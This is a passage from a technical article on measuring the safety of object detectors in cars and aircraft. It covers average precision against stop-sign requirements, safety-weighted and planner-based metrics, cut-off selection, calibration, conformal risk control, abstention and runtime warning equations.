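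Oksuz and colleagues propose an error measure for a single cut-off instead. Each miss and each false alarm counts as 1, and each hit counts as a fraction that grows as its box fits less well. The error is the sum of these values divided by the number of hits, misses and false alarms. For the cats, with all 12 boxes accepted, the error is 0.45. Its components are a miss rate of 8 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent among the accepted boxes, and an average IoU of 0.83 for the hits. These three figures are more useful for a safety requirement than the total, which by default gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight.

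### The stop-sign requirement

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a document from the British Standards Institution (BSI), takes a road-sign detector through the steps of ISO/PAS 8800. The vehicle's safety analysis first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this, and from the frame rate, braking performance and speed of the vehicle, Hawkins derives three requirements:

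- The component must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign on the path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Hawkins then combines all three into a single requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. He notes that someone must still justify this value by showing that it satisfies the original three.

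For the 95% requirement, no such justification is possible. A detector could find 92% of the signs without a single false alarm and never find the other 8%, however low the cut-off. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.92, which it never exceeds, so its average precision would be 0.92. It would pass, yet miss signs in 8% of frames when the limit is 5%. Because precision cannot exceed 1, average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the detector ever reaches. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees a recall of at least 0.90 at the lowest cut-off, but it does not guarantee any level of recall at the cut-off used in the vehicle.

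The average precision requirement can also reject a component that is good enough. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 frames contain a sign, and a detector finds 960 of them and raises 72 false alarms. Its recall is 0.96 and its false alarm rate is 0.8%, which meets both limits if the second requirement means a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Its precision is 0.93. If precision is about the same at every higher cut-off, the average precision is 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89, so the detector fails the average precision requirement.

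It is unclear whether the second requirement means 1%. Read literally, it forbids false detections only if they occur in more than 99% of frames. It could also refer to the model's score and forbid false detections made with more than 99% confidence. It is probably meant to require no detection in at least 99% of frames without a sign.

Even a false alarm rate of 1% is a weak requirement. At 10 frames a second, it allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. At 30 miles an hour, the vehicle would report about 12,000 of them per 1,000 miles, the distance over which the safety analysis counts misses. Most would not cause braking if the vehicle requires several detections in a row or checks a map, and Hawkins mentions using the vehicle's GPS position for such a check. The acceptable rate depends on those later stages, so the requirement should refer to them. Average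 precision cannot replace the false alarm rate, because a test set in which every frame contains a sign has no empty road where a false alarm could occur.

A box metric suits the position requirement least. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a box 0.3 metres too far to one side has an IoU of 0.43 and fails at a threshold of 0.5, although 0.3 metres is well within the tolerance. The same threshold can also pass a box that gives a large distance error. If the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a box with 71% of the true width and height puts a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres, but still has an IoU of 0.5. Keeping the distance error within 1.2 metres at that range would require an IoU of about 0.97. Hawkins gives no IoU threshold for the 0.90.

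He proposes to show that a box whose overlap is too low also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out of place has too low an overlap and so counts as an error.

It would be simpler to keep the three requirements separate and measure each at the cut-off the vehicle will use: recall for signs on the path within 80 metres, false stop signs per hour after confirmation, and position error in metres. Hawkins goes back to separate errors when he chooses among candidate models, weighing the effect of missing a sign in one frame against that of detecting a false one. As with the airport signs, recall also needs to be measured per sign as well as per frame.

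### How far the score holds in fog

A second requirement in the BSI case extends the 0.90 minimum to difficult conditions: four levels each of rain and fog, several glare angles, bright and dark surroundings, signs up to half hidden, and damaged signs. In fog, which is especially hard for the vehicle's sensors, the component must be at least as good at spotting stop signs as a competent human driver. The testers added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images to find the point at which the model failed. The selected model kept its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

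A curve like this is more informative than a single score because it shows where performance breaks down, and therefore when the vehicle should slow down or hand over control. But the text does not define the haze scale. To use the result, an engineer would need to know what visibility in metres corresponds to a haze level of 0.5, and how many signs human drivers miss at that visibility. The metric's weakness also remains, because at a haze level where the average precision is exactly 0.90, the detector may be missing signs in one frame in ten, twice what the first requirement allows.

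### Filters and weights for relevant objects

As Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, average precision also penalizes failing to detect a distant parked car as much as failing to detect a car braking hard just ahead. Researchers have tried to correct this defect in several ways, the most direct of which is to exclude objects that the vehicle can safely ignore.

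A filter needs a rule for deciding which objects are critical. A common choice is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, and the filter keeps objects with a short time. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tried several rules on simulated traffic scenes with accidents. Time to collision picked out only about 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles, picked out 28%. Time to collision assumes constant speed and direction, so it leaves out a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who is not on a collision course until she steps off. A detector tested with this filter could miss about 97 of every 100 critical pedestrians without any effect on its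 score.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers generated the labels from geometry and existing metrics, not from human judgement. Their own rule for pedestrians picks out 45%. A machine-learned filter picks out 94% across all classes of road user, but it learned to reproduce the labels from much the same positions and speeds used to generate them, and the researchers tuned its cut-off on the test data. The general warning still holds, because the evaluation leaves out any dangerous object that a filter drops, and the results don't show that it is missing.

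Weights are gentler than filters. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three values between 0 and 1, for its present distance, for how close it will come if nobody changes course, and for how soon. Each value is 1 − x²/Z², or 0 if that is negative, where x is the measured quantity and Z is the largest value that still matters. The combined weight is

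κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_approach)(1 − κ_time)

Weighted recall and precision then use these weights instead of plain counts. The user must choose the three values of Z, and the choice can determine whether an object counts at all. For example, a car 30 metres away that will pass within 10 metres in 6 seconds has a weight of 0.999 with limits of 50 metres, 50 metres and 30 seconds. With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 4 seconds, its weight is 0.75. With limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, its weight is 0, so missing the car does not lower weighted recall. All three settings are within the range that Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested, and the last gave the highest scores for the two detectors they examined most closely.

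One study ranked nine detectors by safety-weighted average precision on nuScenes, a large public collection of recorded driving scenes, under 1,500 settings. The ranking differed from the one given by ordinary average precision in 567 settings when a detection had to be within half a metre of the object's true centre to count as correct, and in 1,425 when it could be up to four metres away. Safety weighting can therefore change which detector a team chooses. It also usually raises the score, because distant objects are harder to detect and count for less. In one setting, the score of the detector that ranked first on ordinary average precision rose from 0.889 to 0.926, so a threshold of 0.90 chosen for the ordinary metric would be too lenient for the weighted one.

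Weighted recall can also hide a missed object, because the numerator weights detected objects using the detector's own estimates of their position and speed, while the denominator uses the true weights. For example, a detector might find nine cars with a true weight of 0.8 each, overestimate each weight as 0.9, and miss a tenth car with a true weight of 0.9. The numerator and denominator would both be 8.1, giving a safety-weighted recall of 1 despite the miss.

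### Measuring the effect on the planned route

Instead of choosing weights by hand, Philion and colleagues let a planner determine which errors matter. They trained a neural network on recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. For each scene they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, and measure how far the two predictions differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the next few seconds:

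D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of the car being at position x according to the planner given the true objects, and Q(x) is the same probability according to the planner given the detections. In a simplified case with only two options, a planner whose input includes a pedestrian gives braking a probability of 0.9, and one whose input omits the pedestrian gives it 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or 1.76. If the missed object is a car in a nearby car park, the two predictions are the same and the divergence is 0. Where this metric disagreed with standard ones, people shown the scenes agreed with it 79% of the time.

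However, the result depends on the planner. If the planner has learned to ignore cyclists, a missed cyclist does not affect the result. The method also assumes that other road users do not react during those few seconds.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) checked whether such metrics predict collisions. They tested 16 detectors in the same simulated self-driving car, on 36 routes each, and compared the number of collisions with the detectors' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

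| Metric | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (average precision plus errors in position, size, heading and speed) | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Difference between planned routes | 0.770 |

The planner-based metric came last, and simple distance weighting did best. This is evidence against planner-based metrics, but the test used the average distance between two planned routes, not the divergence of Philion and colleagues, and all 16 detectors used the same planner. High correlations show only that better scores went with fewer collisions across these detectors, not that a score of 0.90 is safe.

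### Coverage and single safety scores

Intersection over union (IoU) treats all parts of a box alike, but the near side of an object matters more to an approaching car. If the detector draws a 4-metre box around a 5-metre van, the IoU is 0.8 whichever end it cuts off. If it cuts off the near end, the planner has a metre less room than the box indicates. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two metrics that address this. USC requires the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle and from above, while EC-IoU gives more weight to the nearer part of the object. Requiring full coverage alone would reward oversized boxes, so it needs a limit on how much free road a box may occupy.

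Other researchers combine several factors in one number. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes speed, direction, distance, size and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work and adds lane detection. For each object, it multiplies a criticality, based mainly on time to collision, by the severity of a crash. It then counts the worst miss 16 times and the second worst 4 times, so that many easy detections cannot outweigh one fatal miss. If three objects are all fully critical and the detector misses one whose severity is 1, the object score is 1 − 16/21, or 0.24. A plain average would give 0.67. The paper puts the weights in increasing order, which taken literally would apply the factor of 16 to the mildest miss, so an implementer should check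 the sorting.

In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car approaching an intersection from the left. As the two vehicles converge, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. However, the detectors in this study were statistical models with chosen error rates, and according to the study, the object safety score "cannot guarantee the safety" of a vehicle.

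A single score also depends on decisions that its users may not know about. The EPSM severity formula for pedestrians includes their age, because older people are more likely to die in a collision. If speed is entered in kilometres per hour, failing to detect an 80-year-old at 50 km/h has a severity of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a 30-year-old. Weighting errors by age may be defensible, but a safety team should decide deliberately whether to do it.

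### Measuring the braking that an error demands

Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units. They separate false alarms from misses, since a phantom object makes a car brake for no reason and a missed object forces it to brake harder later. Both calculations start from the constant deceleration the car would need to avoid hitting the object:

a = (v − u)² / (2 · (R − (v − u) · t))

Here v is the speed of the car, u the speed of the object, R the distance between them and t the reaction time. The numerator grows with the square of the closing speed, and the bracket is the distance left once the car has reacted. For a car at 15 metres per second, a stationary phantom at 40 metres and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.5 metres before it brakes. The deceleration is 225/(2 × 35.5), or about 3.2 m/s².

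For a phantom, the metric is the *false speed reduction*, the average deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. Braking at 3.2 m/s² for one second gives 3.2 m/s, which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. For a missed object, they use the highest deceleration needed at any moment during the miss, adjusted if the object is speeding up or slowing down. The table applies their severity bands to a missed stationary car.

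| Distance | Deceleration needed from 15 m/s | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 1.7 m/s² | Safe |
| 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | Moderate |
| 30 m | 4.4 m/s² | Critical |
| 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | Imminent |

A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

When the metrics were applied to three detection systems on two public collections of driving data, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen criticality thresholds. On nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed objects and 76% to 93% of phantoms were in the "safe" band. Raw error counts are therefore a poor measure of danger and can rank systems wrongly. One system produced 40,172 phantom cars and another 36,239, but the second system's phantoms lasted longer and caused up to 50% more unnecessary braking. A third system, which combined camera and laser data, reduced phantom braking by about 90% but missed more cars than either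 of the others.

The recordings come from a car that was not relying on the detector, so they are not evidence that most errors are harmless. In one example, the system fails for 16 seconds to detect a vehicle directly ahead. The required deceleration peaks at only 2.4 m/s², in the "moderate" band, because both vehicles slow down and stop in the recording. A car that depended on this detector alone might not have slowed down at all. For phantoms, the recordings overstate the severity instead. The worst one has a false speed reduction of 200 m/s, far above the speed of any road car, because the recorded car never brakes in response and the braking demand keeps accumulating.

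The count of critical errors is just as fragile, because it depends on how irrelevant objects are filtered out. Kaul and colleagues first discard objects that could not reach the car's path within five seconds. Their main filter ignores lanes and keeps 98% of missed objects. About 90% of the missed cars it classed as critical on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. With a stricter filter based on predicted positions, the number of critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47. Neither count is accurate, because the first includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road and the second leaves out vehicles that might turn.

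Safety-weighted metrics depend on assumptions about speeds, reactions and injuries, and a wrong assumption can hide a dangerous error. Plain counts assume that all errors matter equally, which is certainly false. The practical answer is to report both and to fix all parameters before the test. The weighted metrics are most useful for finding the errors that engineers should examine first. Kaul and colleagues recommend theirs for this purpose, "not safety certification", and say that these metrics do not replace closed-loop validation, in which the car acts on what it detects and the test includes the consequences.

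Closed-loop tests have limits too. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares ways of running a detector in a simulated car on 155 routes, each driven three times. Collisions that braking could have prevented occurred in only 2 to 8 of the 465 runs, too few to distinguish most of the systems. The study therefore also counts how often the car failed to brake when it needed to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. The paper states that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

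### Checking a metric against its hazard

A team can find most of the faults described above before the main test, using little more than the recorded data and a simulator. The stop-sign detector is the example here.

1. Write down the hazard as an event that someone can count, such as "the car passes a stop sign without braking", and the unit, such as per 1,000 miles. Do the same for false alarms. If the metric combines the two, state how many false alarms it trades for one miss, and ask the safety engineers whether they agree.

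2. Trace the event back to the component's output at the cut-off and with the confirmation rule that the vehicle will use. A metric that averages over all cut-offs fails at this step.

3. Try to construct a dangerous component that passes. The detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.92 took one line of arithmetic. Then try to construct an acceptable one that fails.

4. Take the true labels, introduce errors of known seriousness and recalculate the score. Delete all detections of one sign in twenty, then delete the same number of frames at random. Move signs 5 metres further away. Philion and colleagues tested their metric like this, by removing five vehicles per scene, first distant ones and then closer ones. The score should get worse as the danger increases.

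5. Vary every weight, filter and matching rule within the range that experts would defend. If the verdict changes, either justify one setting with evidence about the vehicle or adopt the strictest.

6. Look at a sample of the errors that the metric treats as harmless, and run it on scenes known to have ended in accidents. One pedestrian wrongly discarded is enough to reopen the choice of filter.

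7. Run several versions of the detector, some deliberately worsened, in a closed-loop simulation with the planner the vehicle will use. Check that the versions with worse scores also miss more required stops. Schreier and colleagues needed three days to drive one detector through their routes and about four minutes to calculate its scores, so a team can afford this only occasionally.

8. Record the exact definition, including the IoU threshold, the method of calculating the area, the objects excluded and the version of the software, before anyone sees the final results.

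## Setting the score cut-off and deciding when the component should abstain

A detector's error rates depend on its score cut-off, which its developers choose after training. For each image, the airport network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and it reports a sign if the score reaches the cut-off. The cut-off is part of the design, like the rule that six of twelve images must show a sign, so changing it changes how the component behaves in service. The acceptance threshold, such as the limit of 0.1 misses per image, only determines whether the test results are acceptable.

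### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose the 80 misses and 180 false alarms in the earlier hypothetical test came from a cut-off of 0.5. Other cut-offs give different counts from the same 10,000 scores. The last two columns total the errors, counting each miss as 5 false alarms in one and 20 in the other.

| Cut-off | Misses (1,000 images with a sign) | False alarms (9,000 without) | Cost if a miss counts 5 | Cost if a miss counts 20 |
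|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 20 | 1,270 | 5,020 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 70 | 770 | 2,870 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 180 | 580 | 1,780 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 480 | 730 | 1,480 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,650 | 2,100 |

As the cut-off falls, each miss avoided adds more false alarms. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 avoids 110 misses and adds 50 false alarms, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 avoids only 20 misses and adds 1,020 false alarms.

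If the team can say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, it can weight misses by that ratio and pick the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors. That cut-off is 0.5 at 5 false alarms per miss and 0.3 at 20. Many teams never state the ratio and instead maximise the F1 score. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) cite this practice in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and use a cut-off of 0.695 for a network that finds the runway during landing. But maximising F1 also implies a ratio. According to a formula in Taylor, Picón and Dhakal's *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is 2/F1 − 1, where F1 is the best score the detector can reach. The runway detector's F1 on the test images is about 0.82, so maximising it treats a missed runway as only about 1.4 times as bad as a false one, which few safety engineers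 would accept.

The other method is to set a limit on one error rate and minimise the other. Pai's limit allows 100 misses in the 1,000 images with a sign, so the team would choose 0.5, the highest cut-off in the table that meets it. This suits a safety requirement because the limit comes from the safety target, and the team doesn't have to weigh misses against false alarms. It accepts whatever number of false alarms results. If the team also wants false alarms in at most 1% of images without a sign, or 90 in 9,000, it needs a cut-off of nearly 0.7, where the network misses far more than 100 signs. No cut-off meets both limits, so the team needs a better network or a different confirmation rule.

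### What a score of 0.9 means

Taylor and colleagues also derive the cost rule for a single detection. If a reported object is real with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average. Discarding it costs λp, where λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Keeping it is therefore cheaper when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

For λ = 20 the limit is 1/21, or 0.048, but the best cut-off in the table was 0.3. They differ because the network's scores are not probabilities.

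A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the images that score about 0.9 should contain a sign. Testers check this by sorting the images into bands by score. The counts below follow from the first table, but the average scores are invented.

| Score | Images | Average score | Share with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 770 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
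| 0.7 to 0.9 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 170 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 330 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1,040 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.1 | 7,530 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The network is badly overconfident in the middle bands. Images that score about 0.4 contain a sign only 9% of the time. That is still above the 4.8% limit, so at λ = 20 they are worth reporting, but images in the next band down are not. A developer who applied the limit of 0.048 directly to the raw scores would get more than 1,500 false alarms.

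The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of images in each band. Here it is 0.046, which looks good only because three quarters of the images are in the lowest band. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the same weakness in object detectors, which produce many boxes with scores near zero. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) uses both the ordinary version and a variant that puts equal numbers of cases in each band. For setting a cut-off, the most useful check is the gap close to the cut-off.

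Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, which is 1 or 0. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the example of a network with a Brier score of 0.004 for construction signs, and calls this very good calibration. Whether 0.004 shows good calibration depends on how common the signs are. If 0.4% of the test images showed one, a network that always gave a score of 0 would also have a Brier score of 0.004.

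Deep networks tend to be overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on labelled data, before converting them into scores. For a yes-or-no detector, this leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it only changes which cut-off gives each combination of misses and false alarms. Calibration also cannot help when the detector draws no box for an object, because there is no score to correct. Taylor and colleagues tested a widely used detector on road scenes and found that it drew no box for 11% to 18% of objects, even though they kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

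### Choosing the cut-off on separate data

The developers should choose the cut-off on one set of data, freeze it, and test it on another. If the testers instead use the final test set to find the highest cut-off with no more than 100 misses in 1,000 images, every network that can reach this miss rate at some cut-off will pass, so the test no longer shows whether the chosen cut-off is safe. On new images, the miss rate at that cut-off will be above 10% about half the time.

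Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, split their recordings, using 10% to list candidate cut-offs, 45% to select one and 45% to test it. In an earlier paper, they selected cut-offs on all the frames, which left no separate data for a test.

The developers must still decide how many misses to allow in the tuning data. They can do this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that requires no assumptions about how the network works. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the general form, which replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the position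 of the runway by enlarging the predicted box.

A variant called conformal risk control can set a detector's cut-off, as Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) do in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. For images with one sign each, the developers choose the highest cut-off for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of signs in the tuning data, m the number missed at that cut-off, and α the highest acceptable miss rate. Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen sign as a miss. If images contain several objects, the share missed in each image replaces the count of missed signs.

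With 999 signs and α = 0.1, the developers may accept 99 misses, so they set the cut-off at the hundredth-lowest score. If the next sign comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The network misses it only if it ranks in the lowest hundred, which has a probability of 0.1. For the component's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, the developers need at least 4,999 separate approaches to a sign, and with that minimum they can accept no misses.

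### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

The stated error rate is an average over all the tuning sets the developers might have drawn, so any one cut-off can do worse. With 99 signs in the tuning set, the rule allows 9 misses, and about one such tuning set in six gives a cut-off with a true miss rate above 13%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee for the single predictor a team has. Patel and Jung use Learn then Test, a different method that keeps the true error rate within the limit for at least 95% of tuning sets.

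The conformal guarantee is also an average over situations. The network at airport A misses the sign in 8% of the images that contain one, but in low sun it misses 35%. A guarantee that the overall miss rate is at most 10% can still hold, but it does not limit the miss rate for a crew taxiing into low sun.

When the inputs change, the guarantee no longer applies. Taylor and colleagues set a cut-off on clear days so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate cut-offs for each condition brought misses back to at most 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the detector useless in a car. Separate cut-offs worked better on another dataset, which had real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. This approach also requires a way to detect the current condition, and the researchers'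 attempts to estimate the weather from the camera did not reliably identify fog.

### New equipment and new versions

A cut-off can become wrong even when the model has not changed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ran Google's mammography software alongside the normal work of two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. The researchers had set the cut-off using images from 2016. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they moved the cut-off, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

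The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary measure, did not reveal this. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than one without, and it was 0.98 both in the earlier study and in 2023. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all drift upwards together. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a similar problem with equipment. Giving each type of X-ray machine its own cut-off reduced the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third.

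Retraining can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. The product gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The new version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had called back and found healthy, up from 25.2%. The new version is better overall, with an AUC of 0.976 instead of 0.949, but a clinic that kept acting on a score of 10 would get a different balance of errors after the update.

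Patel and Jung reused a cut-off across two separately trained detectors that find cars with a laser scanner. Each detector consists of four networks, and the component rejects a detection if they disagree about the car's position and size by more than the cut-off. The cut-off let through 8% of the first detector's wrong detections but about 25% of the second's, although the second detector's disagreement measure was better at separating right detections from wrong ones. The detectors also worked on different data, so retraining was not the only change. After any retraining, the developers should choose the cut-off again on separate data, even if the new model separates right from wrong outputs better than the old one.

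### Abstaining on doubtful inputs

The component does not have to answer every time. It can abstain when the score is close to the cut-off, when several networks disagree, or when the image looks unlike the training data. Two figures describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and the *selective error rate* is the share of those answers that are wrong. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" has another meaning, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.)

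Consider a network that misses the sign in 200 of 10,000 images that each contain one, an error rate of 2%. If it abstains on the 500 most doubtful images, and these include 100 of the misses, coverage is 95% and the selective error rate is 100/9,500, or 1.05%. Abstaining halves the number of errors but also discards 400 correct detections. Whether the aircraft is any safer depends on what the system does with the 500 images.

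| What the system does with the 500 rejected images | Missed signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Treats them as showing no sign | 600 |
| Passes them to a second check that finds 90% of signs | 150 |
| Treats them all as showing a sign | 100 |

The first treatment triples the number of misses. The last treatment gives the fewest misses, but it also produces a false alarm for every rejected image without a sign. With a second check, abstaining reduces misses only if the check finds more than 80% of the signs in the rejected images. Those images are likely to be hard for the second check too.

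Kläs and colleagues list several responses to an abstention: switching to a simpler algorithm with proven safety, slowing down, asking the driver to take over, or bringing the vehicle to a safe state. None of these is practical for single images, because at ten images a second, a coverage of 95% means one abstention every two seconds on average. The system should therefore respond to a run of abstentions.

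Results on real detectors are less encouraging than the worked example. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the second compared properties such as brightness with the training images, and the third examined the network's internal values. Together they reduced the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2% to 10.5%. But they also rejected images the detector had got right, which made up 31.1% of the total, so coverage was only 59%. The selective error rate was therefore 17.7%, hardly better than the original 20.2%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left undetected errors in 12.0%. Of the three monitors used alone, the third did best, catching a fifth of the errors while rejecting about a tenth of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too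 low for safety-critical use.

Patel and Jung found a similar trade-off. They required that at most 1% of the accepted detections in a frame be wrong, averaged over frames. The cut-offs that still met this limit when conditions changed, for example to a greater distance, kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector could meet the limit by rejecting everything, since a frame with no accepted detections contains no accepted errors. These results treat frames as independent. When whole recordings were treated as the independent units instead, there were too few to confirm that any cut-off met the limit.

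Engineers can use a more specific check if they know something about the object. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) estimates the positions of the runway's corners and how uncertain each estimate is. It flags an output if the corners do not fit the known shape of the runway, so it does not need to know the correct answer. The uncertainty estimates were well calibrated on normal images, though slightly overconfident.

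### Counting runtime warnings towards the target

If a component reliably warns of its own errors, its model can be somewhat less accurate and the component will still meet its target. Kläs and colleagues express this in an equation, here with simpler symbols:

P(unsafe) ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out − p_warn) + p_out · (1 − p_spot)

P(unsafe) is the probability that the component passes on a dangerous error without a warning. In the stop-sign example, the limit for P(unsafe) is 0.002.

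- *p_test* is an upper bound on the model's rate of dangerous errors, calculated from test results.
- *p_out* is the share of inputs from outside the operating domain, such as images from French roads. It comes from fleet data and expert estimates and grows over time, as signs and streets change.
- *p_warn* is the share of the model's dangerous errors that the component flags at run time. In the example it flags 85 of about 200. To allow for sampling error, Kläs and colleagues count this as 0.30.
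- *p_spot* is the share of inputs from outside the operating domain that the component recognises as such. They assume that half of these inputs come from abroad and that satellite positioning reveals 99% of those, which gives 0.495.

The first part of the equation covers inputs inside the operating domain, and the second covers inputs outside it, where the model is treated as always wrong. Kläs and colleagues also add the share of wrong labels in the test set, *p_label*, to p_test, because in the worst case every wrong label hides a dangerous error. The table shows how the highest acceptable test result changes as each term is added.

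| Included in the argument | Value | Highest acceptable p_test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | | 0.0020 |
| Inputs from outside the operating domain | p_out = 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Warnings about the model's errors | p_warn = 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| Recognising inputs from outside | p_spot = 0.495 | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | p_label = 0.001 | 0.0015 |

One wrong label in a thousand uses up two fifths of the allowance, which is more than the warnings had added. If unrecognised inputs from outside the domain made up more than 0.002 of all inputs, no test result could meet the target.

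The first part of the equation should be p_test · (1 − p_out) · (1 − p_warn), because warnings about the model's errors help only inside the operating domain. In the example the difference is less than one in a million, but it grows with p_out. The figures for p_test and p_warn are also separate statistical bounds, each with its own chance of being wrong, so confidence in the result is lower than confidence in either bound.

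The value of p_spot is the hardest to defend because there is no representative sample of outside inputs to test on. Kläs and colleagues would therefore count only simple checks with a measurable effect, such as checking the vehicle's position. They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but would not count them in the equation.

For p_warn, the component needs an estimate of its uncertainty in each case. Kläs and Sembach's "uncertainty wrapper" adds this estimate to an existing model's output, taking account of the quality of the input. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the wrapper with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave more reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to assess. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the two adapted best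 to individual cases.

The equation contains no term for needless warnings, so a component that attached a warning to nearly every image would have a p_warn close to 1 and could pass with almost any test result. A requirement based on the equation therefore also needs a minimum coverage. Patel and Jung propose a similar second target for their laser-based detector, which sets the share of real cars that must be reported to the software planning the vehicle's path.

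## Building the test set and reporting results by situation

A measured miss rate predicts the miss rate in service only if the test images resemble real use. No test set can contain every scene a component will process, so testers list the conditions that make the task easier or harder, collect examples of each, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

### Listing the conditions and sampling from them

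The list of situations starts from the operating domain. For a car's pedestrian detector, the domain might cover weather, light, type of road and how much of the pedestrian is visible. Each combination of values, such as night fog on a country road with the pedestrian half hidden, is a situation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with language-model agents, says that inputs grouped together should be about equally difficult. This criterion also suits detectors. If the detector performs better in fog by day than by night, the two should be separate situations. The number of situations grows quickly, since four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three types of road and three degrees of visibility already make 108.

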